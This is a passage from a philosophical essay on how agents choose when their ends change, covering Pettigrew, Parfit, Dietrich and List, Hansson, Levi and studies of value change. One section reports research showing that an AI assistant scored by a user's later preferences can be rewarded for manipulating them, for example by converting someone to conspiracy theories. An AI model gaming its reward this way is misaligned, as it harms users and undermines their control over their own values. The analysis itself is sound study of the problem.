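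Unlike drinking the toxin, returning would achieve something Ines now wants. But her devotion to the clinic, once lost, will not come back, whereas the party guest's preference for stopping at one drink comes back the next day. If she stays in the city she will be glad she did, so Bratman's test gives her no reason to return. Even a resolute Ines may stay under the definition of resoluteness that Alberts quotes from Bratman, which requires an agent to follow through only if there has been no unexpected information and no "change in basic values".

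To get the 10 without a contract, Ines needs a kind of resoluteness that survives a change of ends. One can defend this resoluteness by appealing to her later ranking. The later Ines would rather have trained and gone back than never have left, and she had her year in the city only because her earlier self could count on her to return. She therefore did well to adopt the plan by both her old standard and her new one. The argument would fail if her ends changed so much that she later rated never having left at 5 instead of 1. She would then think the plan had harmed her, and only her earlier self, whose ends she no longer shares, would have wanted her to go through with it.

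### Which self has authority

In Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young Russian nobleman will one day inherit large estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he has seen other young socialists lose their ideals. He therefore signs a document that will transfer the land and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks. By the time he inherits, he has lost his ideals and asks her to revoke the document.

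Parfit thinks that she should refuse. This is puzzling, since a person who receives a promise can usually release the other party from it. According to Pettigrew, Parfit's solution is that the older man is not, in a sense that matters for ethics, the person she made the promise to. He therefore can't release her from it, just as I can't release my father from a promise he made to my mother.

The wife may be right to refuse even if this solution is wrong. Her husband asked for a promise that would hold even if he later begged her to break it, and she may owe it to him to keep that promise although he is the same man throughout. Treating him as two people also makes it less clear what right the younger man had to give away the older man's inheritance. Our sympathy with the young man's generosity may also influence our judgment. If he had been a miser who made his wife promise never to let him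 give anything away, few people would want her to hold him to it at sixty.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) called choices that transform the chooser, such as emigrating or having a child, "big decisions". She doubted that ordinary standards of rational choice could cover them, because the person who decides and the person who lives with the result may judge by different standards. L. A. Paul adds in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences change what a person values and that she can't know what they are like until she has had them. If a year in the city is like that, Ines cannot fill in the right-hand column of her table.

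Pettigrew proposes to treat uncertainty about one's future ends like any other uncertainty. If half the doctors who took the training came to rate city life at 14 and half at 6, Ines can use the average, 10. Paul thinks that a person who settles such a question by statistics about other people is no longer choosing authentically. Ines might be uneasy about choosing a life based on survey data about doctors, but ignoring what happened to her colleagues would hardly make her choice more authentic.

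### Averaging over one's selves

If neither self has sole authority, perhaps both should count. As Pettigrew puts it in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a person making such a choice should think of himself as a collective of selves with different values. He proposes that she score each possible course of events s by a weighted average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves give it, and then choose the act with the highest expected score:

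U(s) = α₁ · u₁(s) + … + αₙ · uₙ(s), where the weights α add up to 1

V(A) = Σ P(s | A) · U(s), summed over the courses of events s

The probabilities P are the ones she holds now. All her selves want true beliefs, so none could complain if she uses her best estimate. Their values have no common aim, so a self whose utilities she left out would have a complaint.

The following table applies the rule to Ines, with one self for today and one for next year.

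| Course of events | Today's self | Next year's self | Equal weights | Today, with 3/4 on the present self | In a year, with 3/4 on the present self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | |
| Trains and returns | 10 | 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Trains, does not return | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

If Ines stays, next year's self rates staying at 6 here, not 1, because the self who would have rated it at 1 never comes to exist. Pettigrew defends this with a choice between two menus. The first starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and ends with the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes you hate both, the sorbet slightly more, and ends with the ice cream. You will prefer ice cream to sorbet whichever you choose, yet you should obviously choose the first menu. The choice should depend on how much each self would like the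 life it actually gets.

With equal weights, training and returning wins by 7 to 6 today and by 7 to 5 after the year, so Ines goes back without a contract. If she always gives three quarters of the weight to whichever self is choosing, she will want to return when she leaves but want to stay when the year is over. She then still has to be naive, sophisticated or resolute. Pettigrew can accept this because he doesn't think shifting preferences are irrational.

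Equal weights would have prevented Ines's reversal, but Pettigrew rejects them as a general requirement. Suppose city life would make the later Ines so contented that she rated it at 16. Training and not returning would then score 8, and under the rule she should leave for good because the move would make her easier to please. Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection. The problem is worse in an oppressive society, where people might score highest by learning to value the oppression instead of fighting it.

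His remedy is to give less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present values. In one of his examples, Aneri is choosing between conservation work, which she rates at 6 now and will go on rating at 6, and the police, which she rates at 2. Studies of police recruits suggest that the training would lead her to value conformity more, and she would then rate the job at 18. If her future self has weight α and her other selves share the rest, joining the police scores higher when

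2 · (1 − α) + 18 · α > 6

which means when α is above 1/4. A large change in her values makes the later rating higher but also reduces the weight it receives.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, replies with two cases. Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that in retirement he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Closeness of values favours binding himself to give. Fernanda wants the portraits now but knows she will later prefer to give, so closeness favours binding her later self to pay for portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give more weight to the morally better self. Pettigrew's formula permits this because it requires only that the weights add up to one. But it then offers little guidance until someone decides which self deserves more weight.

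The averages also require a common scale. The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so doubling the changed Ines's figures to 8 and 20 does not change her ranking. But with equal weights, training and then returning would now average 9, less than the 10 for not returning. Pettigrew discusses several ways of matching the scales of different selves, and the result depends on finding one that is not arbitrary.

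The rule's recommendation can also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. In Pettigrew's example, every self of a prospective parent rates adopting a certain child at 2 and not adopting at 1, so he should adopt. But suppose the description also specifies whether the child is an introvert or an extrovert, and the parent's tastes will shift as he finds out which. Adopting then scores 0 under the rule. Pettigrew answers that the description must include everything that any of one's selves will ever care about. That standard is hard to meet for someone who expects a decision to change her in ways she can't imagine.

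### Choosing for somebody else

In *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) ask which self has authority when economists measure a person's well-being. Designers of AI systems face the same question, because a system that advises people can also change what they want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight standards for such a system and find faults in all of them.

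Suppose an assistant made both of Ines's choices for her. If it scored every outcome by her initial ranking, it would have her train and return. If it scored every outcome by her final ranking, it would have her train and stay in the city, because the changed Ines rates staying at 10 and an unchanged Ines rates it at 6. Scoring by her final ranking would therefore reward the assistant for changing her values. Cass Sunstein and Paul raised a similar concern about nudges. As Pettigrew reports it, asking people afterwards whether they approve of a nudge gives the wrong answer if the nudge changed the values they use to judge it.

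Scoring each moment by the person's preferences at that moment can reward an assistant for changing those preferences. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but the exposure converts him, and he rates each later one at 100. Over three or more steps, the assistant gets the highest total rating by converting him.

Using Bob's initial ranking as a safeguard would also protect unhealthy attitudes that he might otherwise have outgrown. It can also require a change that makes someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

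One standard Carroll and colleagues propose allows the assistant to act only if the result scores at least as high as what would happen without the assistant on every ranking the person could come to have. If Ines would otherwise stay, training and returning passes, because it scores 10 to staying's 6 on her current ranking and 4 to 1 on her changed ranking. If the changed Ines rated having stayed at 5, only staying would pass. Carroll and colleagues expect that in many settings this standard would leave the assistant with nothing to do.

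They also observe that people's verdict can change when the story changes but the numbers don't. Ines's figures might describe a year in which flattery and a large salary made her forget her patients, or one in which she realised that she had stayed in the valley out of guilt. Most of us would side with the earlier Ines in the first story and the later Ines in the second, although the tree is the same in both.

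## Whether a formal model can represent a change of ends

The table for Ines's year in the city has one column for her present ranking and another for her later one, but nothing connects the two. Thagard and Millgram's network and the logics of intention revision don't connect them either, because they take her priorities or desires as inputs. Other philosophers have tried to model the change from the old ranking to the new one by holding something else fixed.

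### Properties that start or stop moving the agent

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, begin with the properties of the options. For example, after an attack of gallstones, a man may stop choosing food for its rich taste and start choosing it for a different property, its healthiness, even though the food hasn't changed.

Let M be the set of properties that currently move an agent, which Dietrich and List call her motivational state. A weighing relation, written ≥, ranks sets of properties. Her preferences are property-based if a single weighing relation accounts for them in every motivational state she could be in:

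x ≽_M y if and only if {P in M : x has P} ≥ {P in M : y has P}

To compare two options, one crosses out every property that doesn't currently move her and looks up what remains in the ranking.

Suppose that three properties can move Ines: care for the valley, closeness to her sister, and skilled colleagues. The clinic offers care for the valley and closeness to her sister, while the hospital offers only colleagues. Her weighing relation is

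{valley, sister} > {valley} > {colleagues} > {sister} > { }

where { } is the empty set, for an option with nothing that moves her.

| What moves Ines | What counts for the clinic | What counts for the hospital | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley, sister, colleagues | Valley, sister | Colleagues | The clinic |
| Valley, colleagues | Valley | Colleagues | The clinic |
| Sister, colleagues | Sister | Colleagues | The hospital |
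| Sister | Sister | Nothing | The clinic |
| None of them | Nothing | Nothing | Neither |

In year one all three properties move her, and she prefers the clinic. In year three the valley's need stops moving her, and she now prefers the hospital, though she still knows that her patients depend on her. Her ranking of the two posts has changed without any new information, while the weighing relation still puts {valley} above {colleagues}.

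The theory doesn't specify which properties will move a person, because Dietrich and List regard that as a question for psychology. But they allow one property to crowd out another. Richard Titmuss compared voluntary blood donation in Britain with paid donation in the United States, and suggested that attention to money can make people lose sight of the good they are doing. A letter from the hospital that focused on salary might have the same effect on Ines.

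Two axioms restrict how preferences may vary. An agent must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. And if further properties start to motivate her, her preference between two options that have none of those further properties must not change. If Ines begins to care about living by the sea, for example, this can't affect her choice between two inland posts. Dietrich and List prove that preferences satisfy both axioms exactly when a single weighing relation generates them all. The proof requires that if two motivational states are possible for an agent, the state containing only the properties they share is possible too.

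A modeller could still explain Ines's departure in any year by saying that the valley had just stopped motivating her. Dietrich and List reply that a full application must link motivational states to circumstances that an observer can identify in advance, such as the agent's role or how someone describes the choice. The model then makes predictions about her preferences that can turn out false. Even a limit on the number of motivating properties alone constrains the model. If at most three properties motivate an agent at a time, she can sort her options into no more than 2³ = 8 levels.

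They also argue that redescribing the outcomes cannot turn every change of preference into learning. An agent who changed only by learning would have had to assign some probability in advance to every outcome that later mattered to her. She would also have no reason to restrict her own future choices, but a man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside.

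The constant weighing relation limits what the model can represent. Suppose Ines dislikes crowded wards, so that adding "crowded" to any set of properties lowers its rank. The model allows her to stop minding crowds, but not to start liking them. To represent that change, the modeller would need a new weighing relation, and Dietrich and List give no rule for deriving it from the old one.

### Taking in a new preference

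Preference revision starts after one preference has changed and the agent has to fit the others around it. Sven Ove Hansson developed it in the 1990s, modelling it on the AGM theory of belief revision. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2011) describes how the modeller represents the agent's preferences, introduces a local change, and then restores consistency while keeping the result as similar as possible to the original.

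Suppose that Ines ranks the clinic above a practice in a market town, and the town practice above the city hospital. After a month in the city, she prefers the hospital to the clinic. Simply adding this preference would send her round in a circle, from clinic to town to hospital and back to the clinic. To measure similarity, write each ranking as a set of ordered pairs, with the preferred option first:

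R = {(clinic, town), (town, hospital), (clinic, hospital)}

The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that belong to one but not the other. Reversing a comparison adds 2 to the distance because it replaces one pair with its opposite. Without ties, three consistent rankings put the hospital above the clinic.

| New ranking, best first | Comparisons reversed | Distance from R |
|---|---|---|
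| Town, hospital, clinic | Clinic with hospital, clinic with town | 4 |
| Hospital, clinic, town | Clinic with hospital, town with hospital | 4 |
| Hospital, town, clinic | All three | 6 |

The rule excludes the ranking that reverses everything and leaves a tie between the others. Hansson lets the modeller break such ties by marking some comparisons as the last to change. If Ines's preference for the clinic over the town is protected in this way, she ranks the hospital first, the clinic second and the town last. Protecting a comparison is a natural way to represent a commitment, because her reluctance to give up a preference can differ from the strength of that preference.

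Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for changing preferences as little as possible. Working out a consistent ranking takes effort, and getting rid of an old preference can take more. A preference may also preserve the result of reasoning that the person has since forgotten. And people need some stability to make long-range plans and keep their identity. These reasons support only a presumption against change, which lapses if Ines has at least as good a reason to drop a preference as to keep it.

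She would have such a reason if she had grown tired of country practice, since the town post is country practice too. She should then put the hospital above the town as well as above the clinic. Grüne-Yanoff thinks this similarity can justify reversing all three comparisons. But the order "hospital, clinic, town" already puts the hospital above both country posts, so the similarity alone gives her no reason to reverse the third comparison, between the clinic and the town. Grüne-Yanoff acknowledges that Hansson's model doesn't easily represent conditional reasons, such as "if I change my mind about the clinic, I should change it about the town".

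Which options a person has already compared can also matter. Suppose that Ines prefers the clinic to the town and the town to the hospital, but has never compared the clinic with the hospital directly. A colleague has the same two preferences but has also compared the clinic with the hospital, and prefers the clinic. Both now come to prefer the hospital to the town, and later the town to the clinic. Ines only has to reverse her two original preferences. Her colleague must also give up either the preference for the clinic over the hospital or the new one for the hospital over the town. To represent this difference, the modeller must drop the assumption that preferences are transitive, because it implies that Ines originally preferred the clinic to the hospital, although she had never compared them.

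Richard Bradley's alternative revises numbers. If an agent's beliefs stay the same but the values of some prospects Aᵢ change from v(Aᵢ) to v*(Aᵢ), then the new value of an act X is

v*(X) = v(X) + Σ P(Aᵢ | X) · (v*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)), summed over the prospects Aᵢ

In the original example, staying scored 8 and leaving 5. Suppose the pleasures of the city add 2 to leaving, bringing it to 7, so Ines still stays. If the value she places on an open clinic then falls from 10 to 2, staying scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and leaving scores 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 3. She now leaves, although her estimates of the clinic's chances haven't changed.

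The formula shows how a changed end affects the choice of an act, but someone has to supply the change in value from 10 to 2. Grüne-Yanoff objects that the formula doesn't help with the three posts, because Ines has changed her mind about only one comparison and the formula needs a new value for each post. His own example is a diner who finds he has changed his mind about two of the 23 items on a lunch menu. *An axiomatic approach to revising preferences* stays closer to Hansson's method. It offers postulates for revision and characterises one kind of revision by giving the agent preferences among the comparisons in her old ranking.

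Small revisions can add up to a complete reversal. If Ines has moved from "clinic, town, hospital" to "hospital, clinic, town" and then comes to prefer the town to the clinic, she only has to reverse that one comparison, which gives "hospital, town, clinic". This is the exact opposite of her original ranking, even though she changed as little as she could at each step.

### Suspending judgement between commitments

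Both approaches move the agent from one definite ranking to another. People often spend a long time between the two without a definite ranking, and this condition is central to the philosopher Isaac Levi's theory in *Hard Choices* (1986). He defines a value commitment as a constraint on the permissible ways of evaluating one's options. For example, Jones owes Smith money and can repay her in cash, repay her by cheque or not repay her. If he is committed to repaying his debts, every permissible evaluation ranks both forms of repayment above default. The commitment leaves open whether cash is better than, worse than or equal to a cheque.

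Ines's commitment to the clinic may rule out every evaluation that ranks abandoning her patients as highly as treating them, yet leave open whether she should live above the surgery or in the next village. A single commitment rarely narrows the permissible evaluations to one, and several commitments may conflict. Decision theorists usually assume that a single ranking balances them. Levi denies this and holds that a rational act need only be "admissible", not optimal.

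Suppose Ines's father, who lives in the city, falls ill in her third year. She is committed both to him and to the clinic, and she can stay, move, or split her week between the two places.

| Option | Value by her commitment to the clinic, u₁ | Value by her commitment to her father, u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 1 |
| Move | 2 | 10 |
| Split the week | 5 | 5 |

Until she resolves the conflict, Levi treats u₁, u₂ and every weighted average of them as permissible:

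u = w · u₁ + (1 − w) · u₂, for any w from 0 to 1

An option is admissible only if it scores best on at least one permissible function. Staying scores 1 + 9w, moving scores 10 − 8w, and splitting the week always scores 5. Splitting the week is at least as good as staying only if w is no more than 4/9, and at least as good as moving only if w is at least 5/8. No weight meets both conditions. Ines may therefore stay or move but may not split the week, even though neither staying nor moving beats splitting the week on both functions. If the health authority lent her a car and splitting the week rose to 7 on both functions, it would be best for any w between 3/8 and 2/3, and so admissible.

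Pettigrew's averaging would require Ines to settle on one value of w before choosing. Levi's theory lets her stay without deciding that the clinic matters more than her father, and without willing a new reason, which Chang requires. If a new choice comes up next month, she may still be in suspense about which matters more.

Levi can represent a change of ends as a change in the set of permissible functions. In year one, Ines's set contained only u₁. When her father fell ill, she added other functions, and after some months she may rule out those that give the clinic most weight. The middle stage, when she permits several functions, is useful because a person who uses only a commitment to judge whether to give it up has prejudged the question.

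In *Conflict and Inquiry*, the final chapter of the book, Levi draws on Dewey's account of how such changes begin. Commitments that have fitted together for years come into conflict in unexpected circumstances, which prompts people to inquire whether to revise them. Dewey thought that people who cling to fixed ends want guarantees before they act, and he called such ends "props for a feeling of safety". His account of conflict fits a doctor with a sick father better than one whose devotion fades when nothing is competing with it.

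### A hidden end or a rule of change

An instrumentalist can argue that these models replace one fixed end with a deeper one. The argument is most convincing for the weighing relation, which ranks the valley above good colleagues in both year one and year three. Perhaps Ines valued the valley more all along and merely lost sight of it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes Dietrich and List's theory as essentially a rebranded, somewhat more flexible version of multi-attribute utility theory, which scores options by their properties. In *Reason-Based Rationalization* (2013), Dietrich and List call the way an agent cares about properties her "fundamental preference relation". The comparisons that Hansson protects and the judgements shared by all of Levi's permissible functions also look like deeper ends.

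The opposing answer is that a ranking of properties isn't something Ines aims to bring about. In year three, the valley's need doesn't motivate her. She has no motive to recover her devotion and would not turn down another month in the city to avoid losing more of it. The weighing relation describes which post she would prefer in each motivational state, but doesn't give her a preference among those states. On this reading, the relation is a disposition, which Dietrich and List regard as the thinnest interpretation of their theory.

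Dietrich and List also allow a richer interpretation, on which the relation consists of judgements about what is better. Ines would then still judge in year three that caring for the valley is better than having good colleagues. The model would describe her as no longer acting on her values, and it is doubtful whether her ends would have changed. Within the framework, a critic who thinks she has gone wrong can say either that she weighs properties badly or that she lets the wrong ones motivate her, but the critic needs a standard from outside the model.

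Another test is whether people with opposite ends could share the fixed part. The property developer who wants the clinic closed could revise his preferences using Hansson's measure of distance and choose among his own conflicting aims using Levi's rule of admissibility. Since he and Ines could both follow these rules, the rules can't be the end on which they differ. But they could not share a weighing relation. If "the clinic stays open" is one of the properties, adding it to a set raises the set's rank for her and lowers it for him. Their protected comparisons would differ too.

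By this standard, Hansson and Levi can represent a change of ends without a hidden end if the protected comparisons and shared judgements can later be revised. Dietrich and List hold fixed something more like a person's character, but their model explains more. Given what moves Ines, it yields her preference between the two posts. Hansson's rule applies only once she has come to prefer the hospital, and Levi's only limits what she may choose while she is undecided.

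### How much people's values change

The need for such models depends partly on how often people's ends change. Psychologists have mostly studied this with questionnaires based on the work of Shalom Schwartz, who distinguished ten basic values, including benevolence, achievement, security and stimulation. People rate how important each value is to them, and researchers compare their answers over time.

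Adults' answers are fairly stable over short periods. Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley (2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found that people largely kept their positions relative to one another, so someone who valued security more than most at the start usually still did at the end. Ingmar Leijen, Hester van Herk and Anat Bardi (2022) followed Dutch adults for twelve years and found both changes within individuals and differences between generations.

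In four longitudinal studies published in 2009, Bardi and colleagues found that when one value became more important to people, compatible values tended to rise slightly and conflicting ones to fall. People who had been through more life-changing events also changed more. These linked changes resemble preference revision, in which changing one preference leads to adjustments in others, although the studies did not test whether people made the smallest adjustments possible.

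Bardi and colleagues (2014) compared police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Polish migrants to Britain. In all three groups, people's values suited their new setting early in the transition, which suggests that many had chosen it because of what they valued. The migrants' values adapted most clearly to the new setting, and their lives had changed in the most ways. A doctor who moves to a city hospital may therefore have started to change before she left, and her colleagues' later contentment is weak evidence that the city produced it.

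People seem to expect less change in themselves than they remember. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) studied the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers compared these predictions with the reports of people ten years older. Forty-year-olds, for example, remembered more change than thirty-year-olds expected. The researchers found this gap among young, middle-aged and older people and called it the "end of history illusion".

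They also asked 170 people how much they would pay to see a band perform. Those asked about their current favourite band would pay $129 on average to see it in ten years' time, while those asked about their favourite band of ten years ago would pay $80 to see it now. The first figure is 61% higher, as though people expected their present tastes to last much better than their old ones had.

The main comparison does not follow the same people over ten years, so the gap could arise because people exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this against an American study that had measured the same people's personalities about ten years apart, and found that the measured change was closer to what people reported than to what they predicted. But the check covered only personality, so it doesn't show that people remember their old values accurately. Random differences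 between a person's answers on the two occasions also register as change, which inflates the measured figure.

Predicting little change isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Suppose Ines is certain that her rating of adventure's importance will change by two points in the next ten years, but has no idea in which direction. Her best single forecast is today's rating. A researcher who subtracts today's rating from that forecast will wrongly record that she expects no change.

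Newer work suggests that memory explains part of the gap. Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura (2022) compared Americans with Japanese people and found a larger gap between remembered and predicted change among the Americans, who also tended to see their past more negatively. Their study covered life satisfaction and personality. For values, the 2013 results give Ines some reason to suspect that her 0.3 chance of losing her devotion is too low, but no basis for a better figure.

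### Changed ends and changed beliefs

None of these studies was designed to distinguish a change of ends from a change of beliefs. A person who rates security higher at forty than at thirty may have come to care more about being safe, or may only have learned how quickly a family can lose its home.

Even if a person learned something before she changed, the change may have been in her ends and not just her beliefs. Suppose a child dies at the clinic and Ines stops caring about the place. She already knew that children sometimes die, and the death teaches her nothing about how much good the clinic does. The news caused the change without giving her a reason to think the clinic a worse means to anything she wanted. A change is also hard to explain as learning if it follows a brain injury or a new drug and the person's factual beliefs stay the same.

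A better study would ask about beliefs and preferences separately. Each year, researchers could ask Ines how likely she thinks the clinic is to survive with her and without her, and what she thinks would happen to the valley's health in either case. They could then describe in detail two futures that differ only in whether the clinic is open, and ask how much of her salary she would give up to raise the chance of the open one from 0.5 to 0.8. If the amount fell from $10,000 to nothing while her factual answers, income and other needs stayed the same, the best explanation would be that one of her ends had changed.

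The result would still depend on Ines believing the researchers' description and reading no more into "closed" than they had written. It would also depend on belief and value being separable enough to measure one while holding the other fixed. Philosophers disagree, even in theory, about how separable the two are. In *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value* (1999), Levi traces his dispute with several critics of his decision rule to this question.
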